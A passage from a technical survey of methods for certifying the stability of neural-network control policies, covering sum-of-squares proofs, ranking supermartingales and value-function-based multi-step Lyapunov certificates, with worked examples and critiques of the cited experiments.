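Yin and colleagues write a separate sector bound for each activation function. They assume a range for the inputs to the first layer, propagate intervals through the later layers, and compute a value of α for each unit. They then solve a semidefinite program for P and one multiplier per unit. A second set of conditions keeps the ellipse x'Px ≤ 1 inside the region where the assumed range holds. This closes the gap left by Jin and Lavaei and makes the ellipse a certified region.

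Widening the assumed range leaves room for a larger ellipse but loosens the sector bounds. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a series of ranges and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipse.

Their first policy balances an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 N m. They gave the network two layers of 32 tanh units and trained it by policy gradient, a family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. They held all the biases at zero during training and did not change the network afterwards. With zero biases, the network outputs zero torque at the upright position, which makes that position an exact equilibrium.

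Yin and colleagues' analysis assumed an angle within about 42° of upright and first-layer inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range tanh(v) is within about 0.3 per cent of v, so the first layer is almost linear wherever the certificate applies. They draw the ellipse among simulated trajectories but don't give its area or the area of the simulated region. The motor can hold the pendulum against gravity up to about 72° from upright, so the policy may well recover from states that these assumptions exclude.

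The second policy steers a car travelling at 28 m/s and has the same architecture and type of training as the first. The model's four state variables are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The road's curvature varied at random during training, whereas the analysis assumes a straight road and allows for a steering actuator with unmodelled dynamics of up to 10 per cent.

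Yin and colleagues certified this policy twice, first with only sector bounds and then with added constraints that relate each unit's response at one time step to its response at the next. These constraints use the fact that the slope of tanh is limited. With them, the determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4. The policy was the same both times, so all of that gain came from better bounds. The added constraints require a larger P, with one extra row and column for each of the 64 units. Here too, they do not give the size of the simulated region.

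### What separate bounds throw away

The certificate covered the whole region of attraction in the one-unit example, but a small change to the example shows why certificates for larger networks cover less. Suppose that training had produced two units with the same input, so that u = −1.2 tanh(x) + 0.6 tanh(x). The policy is the same function as before, written differently, but each unit now has its own sector bound. The program must therefore allow for the first response being as small as possible while the second is as large as possible. The proof then needs α > 2/3, and the certified interval shrinks from |x| < 2.98 to |x| < 1.29, which leaves out more than half of the region of attraction.

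A constraint that links the two units fixes this. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, use the fact that the slope of tanh between any two inputs lies between 0 and 1. This forces two units with equal inputs to have equal outputs, which restores the full interval. But each pair of units needs its own constraint, so Yin and colleagues' 64 units would need 2,016.

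### Polynomial descriptions

Newton and Papachristodoulou also drop the restriction to quadratic functions by using sum-of-squares verification, in which V can be a polynomial of higher degree and the multipliers can be polynomials instead of fixed numbers. The solver searches for a way to write the decrease in V as a sum of squared polynomials plus terms that the constraints make nonnegative. If it finds one, V cannot rise anywhere the constraints hold.

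Their clearest result compares several methods on one fixed policy from earlier work, a network with five layers of five tanh units that balances a pendulum. With a quartic V, they certified a visibly larger region than the method published with that network did. They also tried the methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda, but neither found a solution.

Loose bounds on the plant can weaken a certificate as much as loose bounds on the network. On a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, Newton and Papachristodoulou proved stability from every starting state when they wrote the cubic term exactly. When they replaced that term with a sector bound, they could prove stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. This plant is stable even without a controller, so the example provides little information about the network, but it isolates the effect of the approximation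 well.

Korda tested his exact description of ReLU networks on randomly generated stable loops with linear plants and zero biases, as a proof of concept. Tanh networks still need bounds, which describe the network inexactly. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that an inexact description allows several next states from the same starting state, so the Lyapunov function V has to decrease for all of them.

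### Letting the certified region change shape

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, address a different cause of small regions. In the earlier sum-of-squares procedure, the user chose a set Q, and one program searched for a V that decreases throughout Q. A second program then found the largest sublevel set of V inside Q.

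Nothing in the first program favored a V with large sublevel sets, so choosing a larger Q might give a smaller certified region, or none. The user had no systematic way to improve Q. Detailleur and colleagues show that the first step can mislead, using the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x(k). On the interval |x| ≤ 1/2, the function V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 passes the first program. It has a peak at the origin rather than a minimum, so it decreases as the state moves away from the origin.

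One of their remedies restricts the search to functions that are zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in Q. A solution is then enough to prove local stability, but the second program is still needed to find the size of the region.

The other remedy makes Q itself an unknown. The program requires that V decrease throughout Q and that every state in Q lead to another state in Q. All of Q is then a certified region, whatever the shape of V's sublevel sets. Solving for everything at once would not be convex, so the algorithm alternates:

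1. Start with a small ellipse from the linearised closed loop.
2. Keep the shape of Q fixed and make it as large as possible.
3. Keep some of the multipliers fixed and let the shape change, provided that the new Q contains the old one.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the growth stops.

Every round ends with a valid certificate, and the region never shrinks.

In the first of their two examples, Detailleur and colleagues prove global stability for a mass on a spring with a two-unit controller. They built the controller directly from an LQR gain, using a smooth activation function that has an exact polynomial description. The proof needs only the global program, so it does not test the new algorithm.

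In the second example, the plant is linear with two state variables and a limited input. The controller is a ReLU network with two layers of five units, trained on 62,500 samples to imitate model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step. After training, the output layer was adjusted to put the equilibrium at the origin, and two units were added to limit the output. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds. Its final region is smaller than the set of states where the predictive controller can find a plan, but it includes some states outside that set.

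Detailleur and colleagues do not run the old two-step procedure on this example, so the size of the improvement is unknown. No controller with this input limit can bring the state back once the second variable reaches 2, so the certified region cannot extend that far. Their published coefficients put its edge at about 1.1 in that direction. The gap may be due partly to the policy and partly to the certificate, but the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

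### Telling a loose bound from a poor policy

Simulation can often show whether the certificate or the policy is limiting the size of the certified region. If trajectories from just outside the region diverge or settle elsewhere, a better certificate would not help much. Newton and Papachristodoulou checked this for a five-layer tanh network controlling an unstable plant with three state variables. An exhaustive search of starting states gave a region only slightly larger than the certified one, even though V was only quadratic. Enlarging that region substantially would require changing the policy.

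If trajectories that start outside the certified region also converge, the region is too small because of the bounds, the family of candidates or the assumed range. Simulation does not show which of these is the cause, but repeating the proof with one of them changed does. In the experiments on the car and the Duffing oscillator, this enlarged the certified region while the policy stayed the same.

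These experiments reveal less about reinforcement learning than their number suggests, because most of the controllers came from somewhere else.

| Work | System | Origin of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Lavaei | Aircraft formation, power grid | Reinforcement learning, on top of a stabilising controller |
| Yin and colleagues | Pendulum, car | Reinforcement learning |
| Korda | Linear plants | Randomly generated stable loops |
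| Newton and Papachristodoulou | Oscillator, three-variable plant, pendulum | Trained networks, method not stated |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Mass on a spring | Built from an LQR gain |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Two-variable linear plant | Imitation of model predictive control |

Sum-of-squares methods have also worked outside simulation. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) certifies a region of attraction for a network that balances a real two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The network, which also imitates model predictive control, outperformed LQR on the pendulum.

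Only the two oldest methods in the table have certified policies known to come from reinforcement learning, and they use the coarsest bounds. The obvious next experiment is to apply a sum-of-squares method to Yin and colleagues' pendulum policy and compare the result with their ellipse and a simulated region. That policy may be too large, since it has 64 units and the trained networks in the sum-of-squares examples of Newton and Papachristodoulou and of Detailleur and colleagues have at most 25.

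## Ranking supermartingales and the comparison of frozen with trainable policies

Sum-of-squares proofs soon become too large as a policy gains units. A grid check scales better with network size because it only has to evaluate the network at each grid point, so the computation grows in proportion to the network's size. However, the number of state variables limits the grid check. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) used such a check on fixed PPO policies with 256 hidden units, in systems with random disturbances.

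### A function that falls on average

With noise, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)), where ω(t) is a random disturbance drawn at each step from a known distribution. A disturbance can increase V at any step, so requiring V to decrease at every step is usually too strict. The state also cannot settle at a single point while the noise continues. Lechner and colleagues therefore replace the equilibrium with a *target set* around it. They call the set *almost surely asymptotically stable* if, from every starting state, the distance to the set tends to zero with probability 1.

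A *ranking supermartingale* for the target set is a continuous function V such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- for some fixed ε > 0, the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x) − ε, for every x outside the target set.

The idea comes from computer science, where such functions prove that a program with random choices eventually terminates. As in Korda's argument for deterministic systems, V cannot decrease by more than its initial value, so the expected number of steps before the state enters the set is at most V(x(0))/ε. Because this expected time is finite, the state enters the set with probability 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of taking t steps or more is at most V(x(0))/(εt).

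Take x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + ω(t), with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy u = −0.5x and the target set |x| ≤ 0.2. Try V(x) = |x|. Outside the target set the noise is too weak to change the sign of the next state, so the average of V there is exactly 0.5|x|. V then falls by 0.5|x| on average, which is more than 0.1, and V is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 0.1. From x = 1 the bound on the expected time is ten steps. (Without noise the journey takes three.)

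Older stochastic versions of Lyapunov functions require V to be zero throughout the target set, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. A ranking supermartingale can take any nonnegative values there. A continuous function on a closed and bounded domain has a minimum, so adding a large enough constant makes it nonnegative everywhere, and only the average decrease still has to be checked.

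### From grid points to every state

The check covers the domain outside the target set with a grid, so that every state x has a grid point y within distance τ, the *mesh*. Distances here are 1-norms, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the policy, the dynamics and V. Moving from y to x then changes

1. the action by at most L_π τ;
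2. the state and action together by at most (L_π + 1)τ;
3. the next state, for the same noise, by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ;
4. the value of V at the next state by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and hence its average over the noise by no more than that;
5. the value of V at the present state by at most L_V τ.

The last two add up to τK, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average at every grid point, it falls on average at every state in between. There are finitely many grid points, so the smallest surplus over τK can serve as ε.

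In the one-variable example, L_V and L_f are both 1 and L_π is 0.5, so K = 2.5. Near the edge of the target set, V falls by only about 0.1, so the mesh must be finer than 0.04. The steeper policy u = −1.5x overshoots zero, but it halves the distance just as the first policy did, and V falls by the same amount everywhere. It is just as stable, but it raises K to 3.5, so certifying it requires a mesh finer than 0.029. K is far larger than necessary for both policies, because the fall in V changes at a rate of only 0.5. K is calculated as if the effects of x and u always added up, but here they partly cancel.

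The number of extra grid points that a steeper policy requires grows quickly with dimension. Lechner and colleagues' first test system has L_f = 1, which gives K = L_V(L_π + 2). Raising L_π from 3 to 30 with V unchanged makes K 6.4 times as large. The grid then needs 41 times as many points with two state variables and about 69,000 times as many with six.

Even for a smooth policy, a rectangular grid with a mesh of 0.002 has about 105,000 points on Lechner and colleagues' domain, and would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points on the same kind of domain for the planar quadrotor.

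The verifier must also compute the average of V over the noise, which has no formula when V is a network. Lechner and colleagues divide the range of the noise into cells, bound V from above on each cell by interval arithmetic, and combine the bounds. This gives an upper bound on the average, whereas random sampling would give only a statistical estimate. On 100 random pendulum states, a modest number of cells gave bounds close to the average of 1,000 samples.

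The constants L_π and L_V are themselves overestimates. Lechner and colleagues multiply the bounds for each layer of the network, which assumes that every layer can stretch the same input as far as possible. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-layer ReLU example for which this product is 10. Weighting the units by their influence on the output lowers the bound to 6. Using the fact that a ReLU is half identity and half absolute value lowers it to 4, the exact constant for this example. Because L_V and L_π are multiplied in K, their errors compound.

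Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, avoid global constants by using interval bounds with branch-and-bound. They certified a given neural policy on a noisy pendulum in continuous time. Each verification took about 15 seconds, and a run needed about three verifications.

### Two certified PPO policies

Lechner and colleagues keep the policy frozen and find V with the usual loop of fitting and checking. V is a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. The training loss penalises every grid point where the average of V over sampled next states is not at least τK lower than V at that point. A second penalty discourages a large L_V. When the verifier finds a grid point that fails, it adds more sampled next states there and the fitting resumes.

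They tested this on two systems with two state variables each, an inverted pendulum and a system whose dynamics are linear except that the action is clipped to lie between −1 and 1. Both receive small random disturbances at every step. They trained the policies with PPO, using two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and a penalty that kept the policies' Lipschitz constants down. The domain was the set of states with a 1-norm of at most 0.5, and the target set was those with a 1-norm of at most 0.2.

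The verifier succeeded on both systems. Lechner and colleagues also compared a plain grid with one that splits failing cells into cells ten times finer.

| System | Finer cells where the check fails | Rounds | Mesh τ | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | No | 4 | 0.002 | 559 |
| 2D system | Yes | 4 | 0.01 | 3,007 |
| Pendulum | No | 5 | 0.002 | 2,020 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 2 | 0.01 | 176 |

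The paper's headline runtimes of 559 and 176 seconds each come from the faster of two settings for that system. Neither setting was better on both systems, so a user with a new system would not know which to choose. The paper gives one runtime per setting and no count of failed attempts, so its results show that certification is possible but not how often it succeeds.

The pendulum task is also much easier than the swing-up task on which Chang and Gao's fitted candidate failed. A 1-norm of 0.5 keeps the rod within about 29° of upright. With the published parameters, the motor can accelerate the rod more than five times as hard as gravity can, so the policy never has to swing it back and forth.

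### Staying in the target set

A ranking supermartingale places no condition on V inside the target set, so it proves only that the state reaches that set. To prove stability, Lechner and colleagues also assume that the set is *closed under the dynamics*, meaning that no step from inside it leads outside, whatever the noise. They call this realistic because systems typically move little near their stable points, and note that earlier work makes similar assumptions about a neighbourhood of the origin. In a follow-up, *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), an overlapping group, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, object that for a pendulum this amounts to assuming a policy that already balances it.

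The assumption is false for the published systems. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.2 radians is on the edge of the target set. It can reduce its angle only by gaining speed, and in a single step the speed adds more to the 1-norm than the smaller angle subtracts. The motor can at best hold the rod still, and the noise then pushes the state out of the set at least half the time. The 2D system has the same problem at (0.2, 0). Before noise, an action u leads to (0.2 + 0.45u, 0.5u), which has a 1-norm of at least 0.2 for every permitted u.

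Therefore, no policy can make either target set closed. The same calculation at (0.5, 0) shows that the state can leave the domain, which the theorem also rules out. With the equations as written, the certificates prove that the state eventually either enters the target set or leaves the domain. The shape of the sets causes this problem, since a suitable policy could keep either system inside a square that extends 0.2 in each direction.

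Ansaripour and colleagues remove the assumption about the target set with a stronger certificate. Let Δ be the longest possible step. Their *stabilizing* ranking supermartingale must fall on average wherever V ≥ M, including in part of the target set, and must be at least M + L_VΔ + δ everywhere outside it, for some positive M and δ. The states with V ≤ M then form an inner core. A single step out of the core can raise V to at most M + L_VΔ, so the state has to climb a further δ against the average trend before it leaves the target set. The probability that it ever does so is at most

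p = (M + L_VΔ)/(M + L_VΔ + δ).

After each escape, the state returns to the core with probability 1. The probability of N escapes is therefore at most pᴺ. This tends to zero as N grows, so with probability 1 the state eventually stops escaping. For example, if M = L_VΔ = 1 and δ = 0.5, then p = 0.8 and the probability of ten escapes is below 11 per cent.

Ansaripour and colleagues ran two experiments, again with a 2D system and a pendulum, which started from PPO policies but then trained policy and certificate together. These took 3,660 and 2,619 seconds, with meshes of 0.0007 and 0.003. The target sets were generous, covering about 97 and 98 per cent of the domain and excluding only two small rectangles in opposite corners. The learned certificates also identify smaller sets in which the system eventually remains, but the paper only draws these and does not give their sizes. It explains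 how to run the method on a frozen policy but reports no such run.

### Frozen and trainable policies compared

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, tested whether freezing the policy makes certification harder. On the 2D system, they pretrained policies with PPO for different numbers of iterations, giving a reward of 1 in the target set and 0 elsewhere. They then looked for a ranking supermartingale in two ways. One kept the policy frozen, as before. The other first fitted the certificate V to the frozen policy and then adjusted the policy and V together. They ran each setting with pretraining ten times, using different random seeds.

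| PPO iterations | Certified with frozen policy | Certified with trainable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

More pretraining took the frozen policies from no successes to ten out of ten. Training the policy jointly with the supermartingale never added more than one success in ten, and Žikelić and colleagues count only three of the 40 pretrained runs in which it helped. On this system, the quality of the policy mattered far more than whether it was frozen.

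There are too few runs to measure the benefit of joint training precisely, since a difference of one run in ten could easily be luck. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the rise from zero to ten successes is much too large to be chance.

Either the policy or the search for V could have caused the failures in the frozen runs, as with Chang and Gao's PPO candidate. Žikelić and colleagues show that joint training repaired one policy that was unsafe after 30 iterations, but they do not report how many of the 15 uncertified frozen policies were unsafe.

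The training schedule also complicates the comparison a little. The random variation that PPO added to the actions shrank steadily until iteration 50, so a policy taken after 20 iterations was still learning under heavy exploration, and nobody would normally deploy it. The bottom rows therefore matter most for certifying finished controllers, and in those rows freezing the policy led to one fewer success in 20.

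In these experiments, all ten policies that PPO trained without the guidance of a certificate were certifiable, although Chang and Gao claim that stability is hard to enforce without a Lyapunov critic. The task was easier than their pendulum swing-up, so their claim could still hold for harder problems.

### How joint training got stuck

Joint training did badly when it started from a poor policy, even though it could adjust the policy as well as V. Žikelić and colleagues attribute this to a local minimum. In a failed run that started from a policy trained for 20 PPO iterations, V met the decrease condition everywhere except at a single state in the bottom left of the domain.

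A one-variable example shows how this can happen. Suppose the domain runs from −1 to 1, with a target set around zero, and the policy moves every state outside the target set 0.1 to the left until it stops at −1. States that start on the right reach the target set, while those on the left end up at −1. The function V(x) = x + 1 falls by 0.1 almost everywhere outside the target set and fails to fall only at −1. The training loss is an average over the grid, so one failing point among many thousands barely raises it, even though the policy is wrong for half of the states outside the target set.

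To repair it, the policy must push states on the left towards the right, and V must slope the other way there. If only one of the two changes, V rises along every motion on the left. The loss therefore has to rise before it can fall, and gradient descent, which takes small steps that lower the loss, makes no progress. Žikelić and colleagues likewise argue that escape requires both networks to change over the whole state space.

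PPO is less prone to this failure because its reward depends on where the state goes. A policy that sends states to a corner receives no reward there, even if the candidate certificate decreases smoothly along the way. This would explain why PPO pretraining helped so much, and why the certificate's loss worked better for making small repairs to a policy than for learning one from scratch.

### Policies trained with and without a smoothness penalty

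The comparison uses only one system, which has two state variables and nearly linear dynamics. Žikelić and colleagues also penalised large Lipschitz constants when pretraining the frozen policies, with a threshold of 3 for the policy, so these were not quite ordinary PPO policies. The penalty keeps K small, which means pretraining had already adapted the policies to this verifier. Without it, the frozen runs might have failed even after 50 iterations because the grid was too coarse. Neither Žikelić and colleagues nor Lechner and colleagues report a frozen run without the penalty.

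Badings and colleagues come closest to the missing test. Their certificate proves a property related to stability: that, with a given probability, the state reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. They started from policies trained with four standard algorithms, including SAC, for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps, using default settings and no smoothness penalty. They counted a combination of algorithm and training length as a success if at least eight of ten seeds finished within 30 minutes.

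Most combinations succeeded, although longer pretraining tended to make verification slightly slower. The outcome also depended on the settings used to train the certificate. On the pendulum, one choice of settings failed for five of the 12 combinations. Another succeeded for all 12 but failed on other systems for some of the longest-trained policies. In preliminary trials with four state variables and a penalised PPO policy, only five of ten seeds succeeded, with up to 90 minutes of computing.

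However, their loop changes the policy along with the certificate, so it may have smoothed a steep policy before certifying it. Finding out whether ordinary PPO policies can be certified unchanged would require repeating Žikelić and colleagues' frozen runs with the penalty switched off and recording the Lipschitz constant of each policy that fails.

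## Value functions and decrease over several steps

The methods described so far build V from scratch, but most reinforcement learning algorithms learn a *value function* along with the policy, and this function could serve as a starting point. It estimates the total future cost from each state (or the total reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed). Long and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) turn the value function into a candidate certificate. They correct it with a second network and require the result to decrease over several steps instead of at every step.

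### From future cost to a Lyapunov function

Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Without discounting, the total cost J(x) of a motion that starts at x is the cost of the first step plus the total from the next state onwards. J therefore falls by exactly ℓ at each step, and if it is finite and continuous, it is a Lyapunov function. The function x'Px in the 2-by-2 example is such a total cost. Its value at (0, 1), 13.19, is the sum of the squared lengths of (0, 1) and all the states that follow it.

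Reinforcement learning algorithms usually multiply the cost k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The value function then satisfies J(x) = ℓ(x, π(x)) + γJ(x⁺), where x⁺ is the next state, and rearranging gives

J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x, π(x))]/γ.

So J falls only when the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x), which is a weighted average of the present and future costs in which the cost k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^k. J can rise whenever the system has to pass through high-cost states before it reaches low-cost ones, as a pendulum does when it swings down to gather speed.

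In the 2-by-2 example, with γ = 0.9 and the squared length as the cost, the discounted value function J starts at 10.76 from (0, 1), rises to 10.85, then falls to 7.33 and 3.63. The closed loop is stable from every starting state, but J is not a Lyapunov function because it rises on the first step.

### Allowing temporary rises

Long and colleagues replace the one-step condition with one that covers the next M states, x₁ to x_M. A continuous function V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is a *generalized Lyapunov function* if there are nonnegative weights σ₁(x), …, σ_M(x), with an average of at least 1, such that

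(1/M)[σ₁(x)V(x₁) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x)

for every x other than the origin. The weights may differ from state to state. With M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

Long and colleagues prove that the origin is asymptotically stable if such a function exists and the policy is Lipschitz continuous. Since the weighted average of the next M values is below V(x), at least one of the next M states must have a lower V than x. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of states, at most M steps apart, along which V falls. Between two consecutive states in this sequence, the distance from the origin can grow only by a limited factor, because each step multiplies it by at most the closed loop's Lipschitz constant.

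In the example with γ = 0.9, J passes with M = 2 and all the weight on the second step, since J(x₂) is below J(x) from every starting state. The plain squared length passes with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step. It would fail with equal weights, because from (0, 1), where the squared length is 1, its average over the next five states is 2.39.

If the weights can be chosen separately for each state, the best choice puts all the weight on the lowest of the M values. The condition then requires only that V be lower at some point in the next M steps, and one could check this by taking the minimum, without computing weights.

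The relaxation allows simpler certificate functions, but it doesn't make more policies certifiable in principle. When the weights are the same for all states, a multi-step certificate directly yields an ordinary one. In the example, W(x) = J(x) + J(x₁) falls at every step because its change is J(x₂) − J(x). V can be simpler because W, which includes values at later states, no longer has to be written as a single network or quadratic form.

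### How much of the conservatism comes from the test

Long and colleagues motivate their approach with the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and the cost x² + u². The optimal value function is J(x) = Px², and with q = γP the optimal policy is u = −2qx/(1 + q). The state is therefore multiplied at each step by

F = 2/(1 + q), where q = [5γ − 1 + √((5γ − 1)² + 4γ)]/2.

The closed loop is stable when F is below 1, which happens when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.25 the state grows by 22 per cent per step, yet J is finite because discounting shrinks the later costs faster than they grow. A policy can therefore be optimal for its discounted cost and still leave the closed loop unstable.

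Long and colleagues take the one-step test from a 2017 paper by Romain Postoyan and others. The test is to add a quadratic term to J and find matrices that prove the sum decreases. It succeeds only for γ above 0.8090. The two-step version by Long and colleagues lowers this bound to 0.6229, with weights of 1.54 on the first step and 0.46 on the second, and they report that the bound approaches 1/3 as M increases.

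| Discount factor γ | Multiplier F | Does J fall at each step? | One-step test | Two-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.22 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | Yes | Fails | Succeeds |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |

At γ = 0.5, each step multiplies every positive quadratic function of x by F², or about 0.52. The value function is one of these, so it meets the one-step condition without correction. The failure comes from how the test estimates the decrease.

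In the one-step test, the threshold is lowest when the added quadratic term approaches zero, so the test effectively checks J alone. At γ = 0.5, the true change in J over one step is −5.28x² + 3.56x² = −1.72x². Because the test must hold for any action, including u = 0, it counts a cost of only x². It also omits the division by γ and replaces J with the undiscounted value function, 4.24x². The result is −x² + 4.24x² = 3.24x², so J appears to rise. If the policy is known, computing F avoids these approximations.

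If each step multiplies V by the same number, an average of later values (with weights that average 1) is below V(x) exactly when the next value is, so averaging over several steps cannot by itself help such a system. The improvement from 0.8090 to 0.6229 must therefore come from the estimates in the matrix conditions.

An early version of the paper also has a mistake in those conditions. The unknown matrix S₂ appears in its inequality only with a minus sign, so it can be made arbitrarily large. If all the weight is on the second step, the conditions as printed certify every positive discount factor, including 0.25, where the closed loop is unstable. The reported threshold is not that low, so the calculation presumably included another restriction. The conclusion is still true for this system, since 0.6229 is above 1/3, but the example is poor evidence that using several steps reduces conservatism.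 The 2-by-2 example, where J fails over one step and passes over two, is better evidence.

The definition of a generalized Lyapunov function, its stability theorem, and the experiments on neural policies do not depend on these matrix conditions.

### Correcting the value function of a trained policy

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues use the candidate

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

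where J is the learned value function, φ is a network called the *residual*, and β is 0.01. Subtracting the values at the origin is necessary because a learned J is only an estimate and is seldom exactly zero there. The last term keeps V positive everywhere else. A second network produces the M weights, and its output layer forces them to average exactly 1. Both networks have three layers of 64 units.

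Training changes only φ and the weights. Long and colleagues simulate the fixed policy for M steps from many random states and penalise the amount by which the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x). The factor of 0.98 leaves a small margin. The method uses only recorded trajectories, so it does not require the equations of motion.

They tested it on two swing-up tasks, the Gymnasium pendulum and a cartpole from the DeepMind Control Suite. In the cartpole task, a moving cart has to swing up a hinged pole and then come to rest at the centre of its track. The policies came from PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, which learns a model of the system and plans ahead with it.

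| Task | Steps M | Test states | Violations found | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 10,000 | None | PPO, SAC and TD-MPC |
| Cartpole | 20 | 1 million | None | SAC and TD-MPC |

The cartpole test excluded PPO because the PPO policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states. Fitting a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cartpole, on one workstation with a consumer graphics card.

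Chang and Gao failed to certify a PPO policy for the pendulum and blamed the policy. Long and colleagues found no violations for their own PPO policy on essentially the same task. The two policies came from different training runs, so the results don't contradict each other, but the later result makes it more likely that the earlier attempt failed because of Chang and Gao's search for a certificate, not because of the policy. Long and colleagues' candidate function started from the value function, had a learned correction and was allowed to rise for several steps. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most.

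The 15-step horizon probably matters for swing-up. It lasts three-quarters of a second in this environment, a little less than half the period of a small free swing. In the plots of sample trajectories, V rises at times but falls overall.

### What a perfect score on sampled states proves

Long and colleagues checked the condition only at sampled states, so the method does not certify these policies by the standard of formal verification, although they write that it certifies them. If n independent samples contain no violation, one can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the sampled distribution. That bound is about 0.03 per cent for each pendulum policy and 0.0003 per cent for each cartpole policy.

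These percentages are small, but they leave room for sizeable gaps. If the samples were uniform over the state space, the pendulum test could have missed a disc with a radius of about 0.1, in radians and radians per second, which is 0.03 per cent of the space. The cartpole has four state variables, so 0.0003 per cent of its state space is the volume of a box that spans about 4 per cent of the range of each variable. The equivalent box for the pendulum spans 1.7 per cent of each range. The cartpole test could therefore have missed a relatively wider box, even though it used 100 times as many samples.

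The bound also does not limit the share of starting states from which the policy fails. In the one-variable version of Žikelić and colleagues' failed run, V failed to decrease at only one point, although the policy was wrong for half of the states outside the target set. Long simulations would reveal such a policy, but a count of violations over M steps might not.

The test also excludes a ball around the goal, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cartpole. This omission is minor for the pendulum, but the cartpole's ball can include states where the pole leans by almost 29°, so the test covers the swing-up and much less of the balancing. Even if the condition held at every state outside the ball, it would show only that each trajectory enters the ball and returns within a finite time if it leaves.

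Long and colleagues describe formally verifying the policy, certificate and state-dependent weights together as computationally challenging with existing tools. A longer horizon makes a candidate easier to find but harder to check, because a verifier would have to carry bounds through a copy of the policy and the dynamics for each step, as many as 15 or 20 in all, and the bounds would usually loosen with every copy.

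### Formal verification after joint training

In separate experiments, Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs, but by training the policy and V together. They extended the one-step method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* to M = 2 and M = 3. V is a small network for the pendulum and a quadratic form for the other two systems. Instead of learning the weights, they chose fixed ones by grid search, such as 0.4 and 1.6 for the pendulum with M = 2.

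The certified region S is again the part of a box where V is below a threshold ρ. For each state in S, α,β-CROWN must prove that the weighted average is low enough and that the next M states all stay in the box. A trajectory that starts in S may now leave it, but within M steps it must reach a state in S where V is lower by at least a fixed proportion. The same argument then applies from that state, so S still lies inside the region of attraction.

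| System | State variables | Volume, M = 1 | Volume, M = 2 | Volume, M = 3 | Share of the box, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 15.6% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66.5% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4.2% |

The certified region for the pendulum more than doubled, while the other two regions grew by about 10 per cent. Verification took longer because the verifier also had to bound the intermediate states. Long and colleagues report that verification time for the pendulum rose from 11.7 to 39.2 seconds as M increased, and that verifying the quadrotor took more than 5,600 seconds at M = 3.

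These volumes depend on the policy as well as the certificate, because each value of M had its own training run, and the region of attraction itself may have grown. Verifying the M = 3 policy with a one-step certificate fitted afterwards would help separate the two effects. The grid search also gave the multi-step runs several chances at a good result, whereas M = 1 has no weights to choose.

The pendulum is also easier to control. Its motor can exert 6 N m, while gravity exerts at most 0.74 N m on the light rod, so the policy never has to swing it back and forth. The policies are small, with two or four layers of eight units. The formal results and the swing-up results therefore use different pendulums and different ways of obtaining a policy.

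### Exact value functions for noisy systems

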